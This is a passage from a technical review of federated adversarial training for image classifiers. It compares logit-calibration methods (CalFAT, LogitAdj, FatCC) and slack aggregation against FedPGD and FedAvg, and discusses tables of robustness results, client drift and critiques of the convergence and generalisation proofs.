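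Results on IID data support the diagnosis. When all classes are equally common, log π is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax, so calibration should make no difference. CalFAT's natural accuracy on IID data is 74.23%, slightly below FedPGD's 75.89%. Natural accuracy falls by 10 points for CalFAT and 29 for FedPGD when the data go from IID to skewed, so calibration prevents about two thirds of the loss. It prevents much less of the loss in accuracy under PGD-20, which is 13.6 points for CalFAT and 15.4 for FedPGD.

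In the 2025 tests by Qiao, Adhikary and colleagues, described earlier, CalFAT had little or no lead over FedPGD in natural accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### LogitAdj and RoBal

The calibrated cross-entropy has the same form as an earlier loss from *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*. In that paper, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) add τ times the log-frequency of each class to the logits during training, and the two losses match in form when τ = 1. They show that training with this loss targets the lowest balanced error, which is the average of the classes' error rates and so gives rare and common classes equal weight.

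It is therefore surprising that FedPGD's natural accuracy is four points lower with LogitAdj than with the calibrated loss. The LogitAdj runs must have used each client's own class frequencies, because CIFAR-10 is balanced overall and global frequencies would have changed nothing. The two versions may have differed in τ, in the attack, or in how they handled classes with no images on a client. Chen and colleagues conclude that their loss suits federated adversarial training better, but they don't identify which difference explains the gap.

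RoBal combines the same log-frequency term with several other changes. *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for centralized adversarial training. RoBal normalises the features and the classifier weights so that only the angle between them matters, requires larger margins for some classes, and can adjust the scores again at test time. *Revisiting Adversarial Training Under Long Tailed Distributions* (2024) identifies the Balanced Softmax Loss as RoBal's most critical component, and *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) describes that loss as the logit-adjusted loss under another name. The log-frequency term is therefore central to all three corrections in the table above.

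Wu and colleagues also tested simpler corrections on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10 whose most common class has 50 times as many images as the rarest.

| Centralized adversarial training | Natural | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.33% | 29.30% | 28.15% |
| Log-frequencies added during training | 74.46% | 32.45% | 30.55% |
| Log-frequencies subtracted after training | 74.25% | 31.95% | 30.45% |
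| Classifier weights rescaled after training | 73.84% | 39.05% | 28.23% |
| RoBal, tuned for robustness | 74.51% | 33.87% | 32.04% |

Correcting the class scores after training works about as well as calibrating the loss. A federated client could make a similar correction by training with ordinary cross-entropy, then subtracting the log of each class's frequency in its data from that class's bias in the last layer before uploading the model. This would correct the scores but not the features that the client learned from skewed data. Comparing this method with CalFAT would show how much of CalFAT's benefit comes from better features.

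### Removing parts of CalFAT

Chen and colleagues removed each calibrated loss in turn at three levels of skew. The table shows natural and PGD-20 accuracy, and includes FedPGD's scores from their comparison of skew levels for reference.

| Version | Dirichlet 0.05 | Dirichlet 0.2 | Dirichlet 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedPGD | 47.13 / 25.03 | 52.22 / 28.59 | 56.12 / 28.29 |
| CalFAT without calibrated cross-entropy | 52.59 / 20.55 | 63.49 / 20.37 | 61.61 / 22.42 |
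| CalFAT without calibrated attack | 60.05 / 27.59 | 70.60 / 27.18 | 68.27 / 28.56 |
| CalFAT | 61.03 / 29.49 | 71.54 / 29.36 | 69.98 / 30.98 |

Removing the calibrated cross-entropy lowers accuracy under PGD-20 by about nine points, compared with about two for removing the calibrated attack. Wu and colleagues likewise found in centralized training that changing the loss in the parameter update had a larger effect than changing it in the attack.

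The version that keeps only the calibrated attack has higher natural accuracy than FedPGD but is 4 to 8 points less robust under PGD-20, possibly because the log-frequencies hold the prediction near the majority classes and the search then finds weaker perturbations. The version with only the calibrated cross-entropy is clearly more robust than FedPGD at 0.05, 1.4 points less robust at 0.2 and about equally robust at 0.3. Calibration therefore improves natural accuracy much more consistently than it improves robustness.

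CalFAT attacks every training image. To check this choice, Chen and colleagues varied the adversarial share and measured accuracy under PGD-20:

| Adversarial share | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.47% | 2.60% | 1.25% |
| 0.3 | 15.47% | 11.08% | 32.35% |
| 0.5 | 21.08% | 12.19% | 37.31% |
| 0.8 | 25.87% | 13.01% | 38.59% |
| 1 | 31.19% | 15.39% | 41.64% |

Training only on adversarial images (a share of 1) gives the most robustness on all three datasets. With only five clients, CalFAT didn't need the lower share that Zizzo and colleagues used on handwritten characters. The test doesn't include natural accuracy, so it doesn't show how much clean images would have improved it.

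### Little gain under AutoAttack

CalFAT's robustness gain nearly disappears under stronger attacks. On skewed CIFAR-10, it leads FedPGD by 17.7 points in natural accuracy and 4.4 under PGD-20, but by only 0.3 under CW and 0.4 under AutoAttack (22.91% against 22.47%). On the other three datasets, CalFAT leads the best competing method by 0.3 to 0.9 points under AutoAttack.

Most of the images that CalFAT newly classifies correctly are therefore still easy to attack. The gap between natural and AutoAttack accuracy is 24 points for FedPGD and 42 for CalFAT. Wu and colleagues observed the same tendency in centralized training, where many corrections for imbalance raised natural accuracy by about ten points but hardly changed AutoAttack accuracy.

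They also explain how PGD can show a false gain. If a correction makes the logits much larger, the attack stalls on correctly classified images, the weakness Croce and Hein identified. If it makes the logits much smaller, all wrong classes get about the same weight in the gradient, and the attack keeps moving in one direction that doesn't suit the individual image. In their test, rescaling the classifier weights raised PGD-20 accuracy by ten points but AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.1.

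It is unclear whether this affects CalFAT. Adding log-frequencies doesn't rescale the logits directly, and in centralized training it raised AutoAttack accuracy by 2.4 points. But CalFAT's accuracy drops by 8.2 points from PGD-20 to AutoAttack, about twice FedPGD's drop, so at least part of its PGD-20 gain is doubtful.

### How far the theory applies

Propositions 1 and 2 describe clients with unlimited data that train until they reach the best possible parameters. Real clients train for one epoch from a shared starting point, so the server averages their models before they reach the optimum the theory describes. The propositions also require a network that can represent the true probabilities exactly. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) notes that unbiased logit adjustment depends on this condition and calls it unattainable in practice.

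Missing classes are a more serious problem. Proposition 2 holds only if each client's data can determine the shared parameters. If a client has no bird images, its data can't determine the bird score, however many other images it collects. Rare classes cause a milder version of this problem. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* points out that the logit-adjusted loss assumes the same $p(x \mid y)$ in training and test data, and that a few examples represent a class poorly.

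Adversarial training also breaks the assumption of identical images per class, because each client attacks its own model. The log-frequencies can't correct for that.

The proofs also assume a single best parameter vector, which neural networks don't have. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections, or adding the same constant to every class's bias, changes the parameters but not the predictions. Two clients could therefore learn identical predictions with different parameters, and $s^2$ would not be zero. Menon and colleagues say that for non-convex models such as neural networks, training with log-frequencies is likely to lead to a different local minimum than correcting the scores afterwards. Starting each round from the same global model probably keeps clients near the same solution, but the propositions don't rely on that.

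Calibration removes one cause of disagreement between the clients' models, and their predictions after local training are much more alike than without it. However, the published results don't show that the models' parameters converge.

### Later work on logit calibration

Calibrating logits also helps without adversarial training. *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022) proposes a calibrated loss for ordinary federated learning and finds that it reduces the bias in local updates.

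FatCC is a later method for adversarial training. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Logit Calibration and Feature Contrast for Robust Federated Learning on Non-IID Data*, multiply each class's logit by a factor instead of adding a term to it. For a class that makes up a share p of the current batch, the factor is

$$w = a\,(1-p)^b$$

where a and b are adjustable. With a = 1 and b = 2, a class with 90% of the batch gets a factor of 0.01 and one with 10% gets 0.81. FatCC also adds a contrastive loss. Each client averages the network's internal features for each class, and the server averages these across clients. Training then pulls an attacked image's features towards the global average of its own class and away from the averages of the others.

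Qiao and colleagues suggest that an earlier method that uses class priors, apparently CalFAT, may conflict with the privacy constraints of federated learning. In CalFAT's algorithm, however, the client computes the class frequencies itself and sends only its model, whereas FatCC clients also send class features.

Unlike the adjustment in the calibrated cross-entropy, FatCC's factor doesn't follow from Bayes' rule, and it has no effect on a logit of zero. The factor also scales the gradient of each logit, which may help by making majority-class scores change more slowly during local training.

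Five clients trained a ResNet-18 on a fifth of CIFAR-10, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Robust accuracy here is an average over FGSM, BIM, PGD-40, Square and AutoAttack.

| Method | Natural accuracy | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FedPGD | 23.94% | 18.99% |
| FatCC with only feature contrast | 33.70% | 23.05% |
| FatCC with only logit calibration | 35.40% | 24.13% |
| FatCC | 43.10% | 25.38% |

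Under AutoAttack alone, FatCC scores 20.78% and FedPGD 17.74%. Each component helps, but several results suggest that balancing the classes isn't the main reason. FatCC's lead over FedPGD in natural accuracy is 19 points on skewed data and 18 on IID data, where there is little imbalance to correct. The parameter a, which multiplies all logits equally and has nothing to do with class frequency, also has a very large effect. With b = 5, natural accuracy on the skewed data changes as follows:

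| Dataset | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 5 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 63.46% | 74.36% | 96.26% | 96.74% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 28.36% | 40.78% | 53.42% | 67.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.94% | 35.12% | 41.16% | 43.10% |

By comparison, changing b from 1 to 5 with a fixed at 10 changes natural accuracy by 0.1 points on MNIST, 0.6 on Fashion-MNIST and 2.1 on CIFAR-10. Larger logits produce larger gradients, so FatCC may mainly speed up the training of models that would otherwise be undertrained. FedPGD's natural accuracy of only 60% on IID MNIST, an easy dataset, also suggests undertraining. A fair test would use a higher learning rate or more rounds for FedPGD and would include CalFAT, which is missing from the comparison.

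Other work considers class imbalance in the clients' combined data. *FedCART* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing federated adversarial training methods typically assume balanced global data, and proposes refining the classifier to handle rare classes. *You Are Your Own Best Teacher* (2025), which studies ordinary federated learning, argues that when global data is imbalanced, image counts are an unreliable measure of how well a client represents a class. It instead estimates an effective class distribution during training, and the server averages the clients' estimates to approximate the global distribution.

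Global imbalance also affects what a calibrated model should predict. CalFAT aims for predictions that are correct when all classes are equally common, as in the balanced CIFAR-10 test set. A hospital where one disease is a hundred times as common as another may want different probabilities. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* describes a version of logit adjustment that replaces the training class frequencies with those expected in use. For a CalFAT model, this would mean adding the logarithms of the expected frequencies to the global model's logits at test time.

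## Client drift, stronger attacks and slack aggregation

Skewed class frequencies push local models apart even in ordinary federated training. Zhu and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes this worse because each client attacks its images with its own biased model. The attacked images carry that bias, and training on them drives the local models further apart. They propose slack aggregation, which changes only how the server averages the local models.

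### How an attack can amplify a client's bias

After a few batches of a round, a client whose images are mostly cats and frogs has a model biased towards those classes. PGD uses that model's gradients to perturb the images, so the perturbations exploit decision boundaries that may differ from other clients'. Training on the perturbed images moves the boundaries again, so the client attacks its next batch using a model that has drifted further. Ordinary training doesn't have this feedback loop because its images don't depend on the model.

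Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two clients that train small networks to separate two classes of points in a plane. When a client trained on attacked versions of its own points, its boundary became more biased towards its own data, because it had none of the other client's points to correct it.

The limit that Liu and colleagues derived for central training suggests how the effect could scale with the attack. Suppose two clients have the same images and their parameters are a distance d apart. After one gradient step with learning rate η, the distance is at most $(1+\eta a)d + 2\eta\varepsilon b$, where a and b are the constants from that limit. Starting from almost no distance, S steps can therefore separate the two models by up to

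$$\frac{2\varepsilon b}{a}\left((1+\eta a)^S - 1\right)$$

This is proportional to the perturbation bound ε. It is only a worst case, but it doesn't require skewed labels, so clients with IID data could drift apart in the same way.

### Measured drift and the late fall in robustness

Zhu and colleagues measure client drift as the average distance $\|\theta_k - \bar\theta\|_2$ between each local model and the mean of the local models. On skewed CIFAR-10 and SVHN data, drift was larger when clients trained against stronger attacks. Robust accuracy also peaked and then fell, and it fell further with stronger training attacks. The next table shows how many points of robust accuracy the model lost between its best and last epochs, with the same test attack for every training bound.

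| Training bound | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | – | 4.65 |
| 2/255 | 6.33 | 5.63 |
| 4/255 | 11.16 | 6.43 |
| 8/255 | 13.06 | – |

Both trends fit the diagnosis, but each could have another cause. A model trained against a weak attack normally has lower robust accuracy to begin with, so it has less to lose. Drift can also rise without clients disagreeing more. If a stronger attack makes every client's update 20% longer, drift rises by 20% even if the updates' directions don't change. Dividing drift by the average update length would correct for this, and repeating the measurement on IID data would show how much of the increase depends on skew.

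### How slack aggregation works

Slack aggregation, which Zhu and colleagues call SFAT, gives more weight to the clients with the smallest adversarial loss. Each client sends the server one extra number, its mean loss $L_k$ on attacked training images. The server then does the following, where $\hat K$ is the number of clients to favour and α sets the strength:

```
receive θ_k and L_k from every client k
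score each client by (n_k / n) · L_k
r_k ← (1 + α) / (1 − α) for the K̂ clients with the lowest scores
r_k ← 1 for all other clients
θ ← Σ r_k · n_k · θ_k / Σ r_k · n_k
```

With five equal clients, $\hat K = 1$ and α = 1/6, the favoured client gets a factor of (7/6)/(5/6) = 1.4. The factors add up to 5.4, so its weight is 1.4/5.4 ≈ 0.26 and each of the others gets 1/5.4 ≈ 0.185. FedAvg would give every client a weight of 0.20.

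Zhu and colleagues derive this rule by relaxing the adversarial objective. FedAvg's objective is the sum of the scores $s_k = (n_k/n)L_k$. Sorting them in ascending order, the relaxed objective is:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\alpha} = (1+\alpha)\sum_{k=1}^{\hat K} s_k + (1-\alpha)\sum_{k=\hat K+1}^{K} s_k$$

Subtracting it from the original objective leaves

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k - \mathcal{L}^{\alpha} = \alpha\left(\sum_{k=\hat K+1}^{K} s_k - \sum_{k=1}^{\hat K} s_k\right) \ge 0$$

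The difference can't be negative if $\hat K$ is at most half of K, because the second group then has at least as many clients and each has at least as high a score. The relaxed objective is therefore a lower bound on the original. The two are equal when α = 0, and the gap widens as α increases. By this formula, a larger $\hat K$ narrows the gap, because it moves scores from the first sum in the brackets to the second, although Zhu and colleagues state that raising $\hat K$ lowers the relaxed objective. They describe this as relaxing the inner maximisation, but every client still runs the full PGD attack, and only the weight of its result changes.

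Suppose the five clients have losses of 1.2, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8 and 1.9. The original objective is 1.60 and the relaxed one is 1.41. Most of this reduction comes from the weights in the relaxed objective, 0.233 for the favoured client and 0.167 for each of the others, which sum to only 0.9. The server must rescale them to sum to one to avoid shrinking the model's parameters. With the rescaled weights the objective is 1.57, so favouring the low-loss client reduces it by only 0.03.

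When clients hold different numbers of images, rescaling can break the bound. If one client has 100 images with a mean loss of 2 and another has 900 images with a mean loss of 1, their scores are 0.2 and 0.9. The server therefore raises the small client's weight even though its images are harder, and the objective rises from 1.10 to 1.13. The method still raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 33.2% to 36.4% when Zhu and colleagues gave ten clients between 1,000 and 8,000 CIFAR-10 images each.

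### What the convergence theorems leave open

Zhu and colleagues prove two convergence results. One concerns central training on the relaxed objective. It assumes that the loss is smooth in both the parameters and the image, that the variance of the gradients is bounded, and that the loss is strongly concave in the image, so that the inner maximisation has a single solution. Deep networks don't generally satisfy the concavity assumption. Under these conditions, the limit on the average squared gradient is the usual limit for adversarial training multiplied by

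$$1 + \alpha\,\frac{\xi}{n}$$

where ξ is the number of images on the favoured clients minus the number on the others, averaged over training. For five equal clients with α = 1/6, this factor is 1 − 0.6/6 = 0.9, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as faster convergence.

But 0.9 is the sum of the weights before rescaling. Multiplying any loss by a number below one shrinks its gradient without bringing training closer to a solution. Once the server rescales the weights, the factor becomes one and the advantage disappears. The factor also depends only on how many images the favoured clients have, so favouring the client with the highest loss would give the same result.

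The theorem for federated training assumes that the loss is smooth and strongly convex in the parameters, that gradients have bounded size and variance, and that the learning rate falls over time. After T rounds, the distance from the lowest possible value of the relaxed objective is at most

$$\frac{\kappa\,\big(4B+\lambda^2\gamma\,d_0\big)}{2\lambda\,(T+\gamma-1)}$$

Here λ measures the convexity, κ is the ratio of smoothness to convexity, γ is a constant, and $d_0$ is the expected squared distance between the starting parameters and the best ones. B combines the noise in the clients' gradients, the differences between their best achievable losses and the amount of local training. Slack aggregation changes the first two, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the net effect is indefinite. They describe a case near the optimum in which B becomes smaller, and their training-loss curves fall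 faster with slack aggregation. The theorem doesn't establish faster convergence in general, and it concerns the relaxed loss, not accuracy under attack.

### Gains, and losses when the weights are reversed

Slack aggregation raised robust accuracy on all three skewed benchmarks. Each cell gives natural, PGD-20 and AutoAttack accuracy, averaged over several runs.

| Dataset | FedAvg | Slack aggregation |
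|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.13 / 32.56 / 29.17 | 63.36 / 37.14 / 31.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.63 / 15.40 / 12.23 | 35.65 / 16.24 / 12.45 |
| SVHN | 91.52 / 68.98 / 66.59 | 91.26 / 72.04 / 68.89 |

On CIFAR-10, the gain was 4.6 points under PGD-20 but 2.5 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the AutoAttack gain was only 0.2 points. In a larger test, with CelebA's celebrity photographs divided among 455 clients, accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 22.2% to 24.1%.

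The method also works with other local losses. In a separate CIFAR-10 comparison, it raised PGD-20 accuracy by 3.0 points for standard PGD training, 3.5 for TRADES (from 31.64% to 35.10%) and 2.6 for MART (from 36.27% to 38.90%). Natural accuracy rose in all three cases. A user can therefore choose the local loss and the aggregation rule separately, at least among these combinations.

Reversing the rule gives the strongest evidence that it matters which client the server favours. Zhu and colleagues varied the factor for the client with the smallest loss. Factors below one give that client less weight than the others. The last two columns each show natural and PGD-20 accuracy.

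| Factor | Weight of the lowest-loss client | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.26 | 63.44 / 37.17 | 90.60 / 73.12 |
| 1.2 | 0.23 | 62.26 / 35.83 | 91.25 / 71.72 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 57.45 / 32.58 | 91.24 / 68.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 50.45 / 27.86 | 90.03 / 64.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 40.47 / 24.36 | 89.46 / 58.64 |

PGD-20 accuracy falls with each row down the table. Reversed weighting also increased drift, as expected from the diagnosis. Lowering one client's weight from 0.20 to 0.13 reduces natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a surprising 17 points, so the damage must build up over many rounds.

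Another possible explanation doesn't involve drift. A client with a low loss probably holds classes that the global model already recognises well. Reducing that client's weight makes the model worse at recognising those classes, until the client's loss rises and another client has the lowest loss. Reversed weighting would then keep reducing accuracy on the classes the model has learned best, while slack aggregation would protect it. Tracking accuracy on each class from round to round would show whether this happens.

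Other comparisons suggest that the benefit is specific to adversarial training. Applying the same weights to ordinary federated training lowered natural accuracy. FedSoftBetter, a reweighting rule designed for ordinary federated learning, reached 32.78% accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, barely above FedAvg. Gradually reducing the favoured client's factor from 1.4 to 1.0 during training gave 36.23%, about a point less than keeping it at 1.4, which is consistent with the problem being worst late in training.

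### Robust overfitting as another explanation

The late drop in robustness could also be robust overfitting, where robustness improves on training images but declines on new ones. This problem motivated GAIRAT. Rice, Wong and Kolter studied it in centralized training in 2020, so it doesn't require clients with different data.

Zhu and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell much more in federated training than in central training. This is evidence against overfitting as the whole explanation, but federation also makes overfitting easier. Each of their five clients trains on about 10,000 images instead of 50,000, and makes 1,000 passes over them (ten local epochs in each of 100 rounds), while the central GAIRAT runs lasted 120 epochs. Training one central model on 10,000 balanced images for 1,000 epochs would show how much robustness it loses without differences between clients.

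A test on SVHN gives direct evidence of overfitting. Zhu and colleagues held back part of each client's data and compared accuracy under attack on the training images and the held-back images. With FedAvg, accuracy averaged 84.0% on the training images and 67.3% on the held-back ones. Differences between clients can't explain this 16.7-point gap, because each comparison used images from a single client. Slack aggregation reduced the gap only to 15.9 points.

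The results on IID data fit the diagnosis less well. If slack aggregation works by countering client differences caused by skewed data, it should help little when all clients have the same distribution. These CIFAR-10 scores differ slightly from the averages above.

| Training | Natural | PGD-20 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 66.47% | 38.18% | 37.04% | 34.48% |
| IID, FedAvg | 69.35% | 37.43% | 35.72% | 33.96% |
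| IID, slack aggregation | 67.43% | 42.78% | 37.91% | 36.20% |
| Skewed, FedAvg | 57.45% | 32.58% | 30.52% | 29.20% |
| Skewed, slack aggregation | 63.44% | 37.17% | 33.99% | 32.36% |

Under PGD-20, slack aggregation adds 5.4 points on IID data and 4.6 on skewed data. Under AutoAttack, it adds 2.2 and 3.2. On IID data, FedAvg is already within a point of central training under both attacks, so there is almost no loss from federation for slack aggregation to recover. Yet slack aggregation beats central training there by 4.6 points under PGD-20, so it must do more than undo the effects of skewed data.

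Natural accuracy matches the diagnosis more closely, since slack aggregation raises it by 6.0 points on skewed data but lowers it by 1.9 points on IID data.

Zhu and colleagues reply that adversarial training can make models differ even on IID data, because independently initialised networks may overfit in different directions. In FedAvg, however, all clients begin each round from the same global model. Their models can still separate during local training, as the worst-case calculation above allows, but the reply then relies on robust overfitting as part of the cause. It also shifts the explanation from skewed data to model differences of any origin. The published drift measurements don't cover IID data.

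A simple control would be to give the extra weight to a random client in each round. If that helped as much on IID data, the gain would come from uneven averaging, not from the choice of client.

### Less drift doesn't reliably mean more robustness

Another test uses FedProx, which penalises a local model for moving away from the global model. The next table compares drift and PGD-20 accuracy on CIFAR-10 with five clients holding equal or unequal amounts of data.

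| Method | Equal: drift, round 100 | Equal: PGD-20 | Unequal: drift, round 10 | Unequal: drift, round 100 | Unequal: PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 23.49 | 32.56% | 13.96 | 28.53 | 31.50% |
| FedAvg with slack | 21.86 | 37.14% | 14.15 | 26.93 | 33.87% |
| FedProx | 12.61 | 33.83% | 5.36 | 16.47 | 31.90% |
| FedProx with slack | 10.81 | 36.64% | 6.28 | 11.14 | 35.16% |

With equal clients, FedProx cuts drift by 46% and adds 1.3 points of robust accuracy, while slack aggregation cuts drift by only 7% and adds 4.6 points. Combining them gives the lowest drift, but slightly lower robust accuracy than slack aggregation alone. These results suggest that the amount of drift does not determine robustness.

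Zhu and colleagues respond that FedProx and slack aggregation address different problems. They attribute the late fall to the growth of drift during training, not to its overall level. The runs with unequal clients allow a rough check. From round 10 to round 100, drift grows by a factor of 3.1 with FedProx, 2.0 with FedAvg, 1.9 with slack aggregation and 1.8 with both. The two methods with the slowest growth are also the most robust, so growth fits the results better than the level does. But FedProx, with the fastest growth, is still slightly more robust than FedAvg, and four runs are too few to settle the matter.

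Reducing local training gives a similar result. Clients that train for one local epoch instead of ten have less time to diverge, so slack aggregation should have less drift to correct. Its PGD-20 gain on CIFAR-10 was 3.9 points with one epoch and 4.6 with ten.

Parameter distance may be a poor measure of how much the local models' predictions differ. Two networks can make similar predictions even when their parameters are far apart, or differ on a few classes when their parameters are close. FedProx is designed to reduce this distance, but that doesn't guarantee that the models make the same predictions on attacked images. Measuring how often local models' predictions differ on the same attacked image would test the diagnosis more directly.

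### Does the rule favour clients with easy data?

A server that gives more weight to clients with low loss could neglect the clients that most need help. Low loss is also ambiguous because, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, a client's bias may produce it, for example if the client's model has become very good at its two main classes.

They report that each of the five clients on CIFAR-10 was favoured about equally often. The gap in training accuracy between the best and worst client was 32.40 points with FedAvg and 32.23 with slack aggregation. Their table of robust training accuracy shows a 21-point gap for FedAvg (59.35% on the worst client and 80.37% on the best), so the two comparisons must use different measures or runs.

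In that table, slack aggregation adds 2.9 points for the best CIFAR-10 client but only 0.6 for a client that started at 66%, so it may somewhat favour the stronger client. The results on held-back SVHN images are better evidence because they test the model on new data from each client. Accuracy on these images rose for all five clients, and the weakest gained the most, from 61.97% to 63.48%.

These tests use artificial clients whose data is of similar quality. No experiment so far includes a client like a hospital with an old, noisy scanner, which might have a high loss in every round and never receive the extra weight. *Slack Federated Adversarial Training* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same diagnosis but extends the method to allow some clients to train only on clean images. A single ranking by loss would tend to favour those clients, because they face no attack. The extended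 method, SFAT*, averages the models hierarchically.

### Generalisation theory

A separate line of work asks how much worse a federated model performs on new images than on its training images. Ding, An and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Smoothness Approximation Method Facilitate Generalization for Federated Adversarial Learning?*, relate this gap to both attack strength and differences between clients. For client i they derive:

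$$\|g_i - g\| \;\le\; 2\,D_i\,(3L + \rho L_z)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the client's expected adversarial loss, and $g$ is the average of these gradients over all clients. The attack strength is ρ, and L and $L_z$ describe how fast the loss and its gradient can change. $D_i$ is the largest of three distances between distributions: from the client's clean data to all clients' clean data, from the client's clean data to its attacked data, and from all clients' clean data to all clients' attacked data.

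The inequality doesn't prove Ding and colleagues' conclusion that stronger attacks increase the differences between clients, because it only sets an upper limit. For example, on IID data all clients have the same expected gradient, so the left side is zero, but the right side is positive whenever the attack changes the data. The inequality also compares clients at the same parameters θ, while the amplification that Zhu and colleagues describe comes from clients attacking different local models.

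For one way of handling the adversarial loss, which is not smooth, the generalisation gap after T rounds is at most of the order

$$\rho T\log T + \frac{T\sqrt{\Delta\log T}}{m\,n_{\min}} + \frac{T\log T\,(\rho+1)\,D_{\max}}{m\,n_{\min}}$$

with m clients, $n_{\min}$ images on the smallest client, Δ for how far the initial loss is from the minimum, and $D_{\max}$ for the largest $D_i$. The last term links the gap to differences between clients. But the first term also grows with the strength of the attack, and it doesn't depend on the clients at all. The theory therefore allows a stronger attack to worsen overfitting without any drift.

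For slack aggregation, Ding and colleagues divide the last two terms by $1 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{2\hat K}{m}$. With five clients, $\hat K = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/6$, this is 1.08, so the terms shrink by about 7%. Even that reduction is doubtful, because the proof doubles an upper bound for clients with reduced weight and subtracts an upper bound for clients with increased weight, and subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't give a valid upper bound. Slack aggregation also raises the favoured client's weight in the average from 0.20 to 0.26, which makes the global model more sensitive to each of that client's images.

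The experiments are more persuasive than the bound. On SVHN with 40 clients, the gap between training and test accuracy grew with attack strength and label skew, and slack aggregation with a suitable α reduced it. Randomised smoothing, in which each client averages its gradients over several randomly shifted copies of its parameters, gave the smallest gap. Because it changes the client's own training, a server could combine it with slack aggregation.

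### Later tests of the drift explanation

The most detailed recent test is in the 2026 version of the work by Aldahdooh and colleagues. They trained 12 variants of vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10 with five clients. They started every model from weights trained on ImageNet and used seven-step PGD as the training attack. In the skewed splits, each client had images from only four or two classes.

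FedProx, FedGate and Scaffold are designed to reduce drift, but across the two splits their robust accuracy was lower than FedAvg's in 64 of 72 comparisons. The drift explanation could still be right, because the methods may have failed to reduce drift. Under FedGate and Scaffold, agreement among the features of different local models and the global model was unstable in a later layer.

Their own rule, FedWAvg, gives more weight to clients whose last layer points in a similar direction to the global model's. Client k's weight is proportional to $\exp(q\,c_k)$, where $c_k$ is the cosine similarity between the two layers. If two clients' similarities differ by 0.1, the more similar client gets 1.1 times the other's weight when q = 1 and 2.7 times when q = 10. With two classes per client and q = 10, robust accuracy was higher than FedAvg's for 10 of the 12 models, but with four classes per client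 it was higher for only three. Every score in the two-class split was below 15%, and a constant prediction would score 10%, so the gains are little evidence of usable robustness.

Aldahdooh and colleagues prove that the weighted average of directional drift in the last layer is never higher with FedWAvg than with FedAvg. This is because FedWAvg gives less weight to the clients that drift most, but the clients themselves may drift just as far. They describe the link between lower drift and better robustness as an open theoretical question.

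They also found that clients' last layers differed more in adversarial than in ordinary training on equally skewed data, which appears to confirm the amplification. However, the learning rate was 0.1 in adversarial training and 0.03 in ordinary training, and larger steps alone could increase drift. The differences also occurred mostly in about the first ten rounds, whereas Zhu and colleagues saw drift grow for 100 rounds. Pre-trained networks, a falling learning rate and a different measure of drift could all contribute to that contrast.

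Two other papers bear on the question less directly. *RobQFL* (2025), which studies federated learning with quantum models, gives conflicting gradients as one reason adversarial training helps less on non-IID data, and suggests that more adversarial training amplifies the conflict. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* reduces the skew by adding a shared set of IID images to every client's data. This raised both natural and robust accuracy, which supports the view that skew harms robustness, but the paper doesn't test whether stronger attacks amplify that harm. An experiment to test this would have to vary skew and attack strength independently while keeping the learning rate and the amount of training fixed.

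## Local epochs, federated optimisers and guidance from the global model

Unlike slack aggregation, most other ways of limiting client drift change how clients train. Clients can train for fewer epochs per round, add a penalty or correction that keeps their models closer together, or get some of their training signal from the global model.

### Local epochs

With more local epochs, a client's model makes more progress per round but also drifts further from the other clients' models. Shah and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with five clients, their fixed split and a convolutional network called Network in Network. With one local epoch, FedPGD reached the best final natural and robust accuracy but needed about 800 rounds to converge, while ordinary federated training needed 300. With 5 or 20 epochs, robust accuracy reached almost the same level much sooner, then dropped significantly as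 training continued.

To check whether drift could explain the drop, they compared the local models layer by layer with singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). This method describes each neuron by its outputs on a set of images and scores the similarity of two layers from 0 to 1. Unlike parameter distance, the score doesn't change if one layer is a rotated or rescaled version of the other. The models were less similar after 50 local epochs than after 20, and generally less similar with adversarial training than with ordinary training. The differences were largest near the output. The scores cover only two of the five clients, but they suggest that drift changes what the networks compute as well as their parameters.

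Zhu and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they reduced the number of local epochs in FedPGD:

| Dataset | Local epochs | Natural | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 57.45% | 32.58% | 30.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 57.61% | 33.18% | 32.16% |
| SVHN | 2 | 91.24% | 68.87% | 67.39% |
| SVHN | 1 | 91.21% | 69.35% | 68.28% |

On CIFAR-10, going from ten local epochs to one raises accuracy by 0.6 points under PGD-20 and 1.6 under CW. The two groups used the same network, split, number of clients and batch size, so the most likely reason they disagree is that they report different rounds. Zhu and colleagues probably report the best round or one close to it, and in Shah and colleagues' experiments, runs with many local epochs also came close to the one-epoch result before they declined. If so, the number of local epochs has little effect on the best round but a large effect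 on the last. Clients can use many local epochs to reduce communication if they hold back some images, test the global model on attacked versions of them after each round, and keep the best model.

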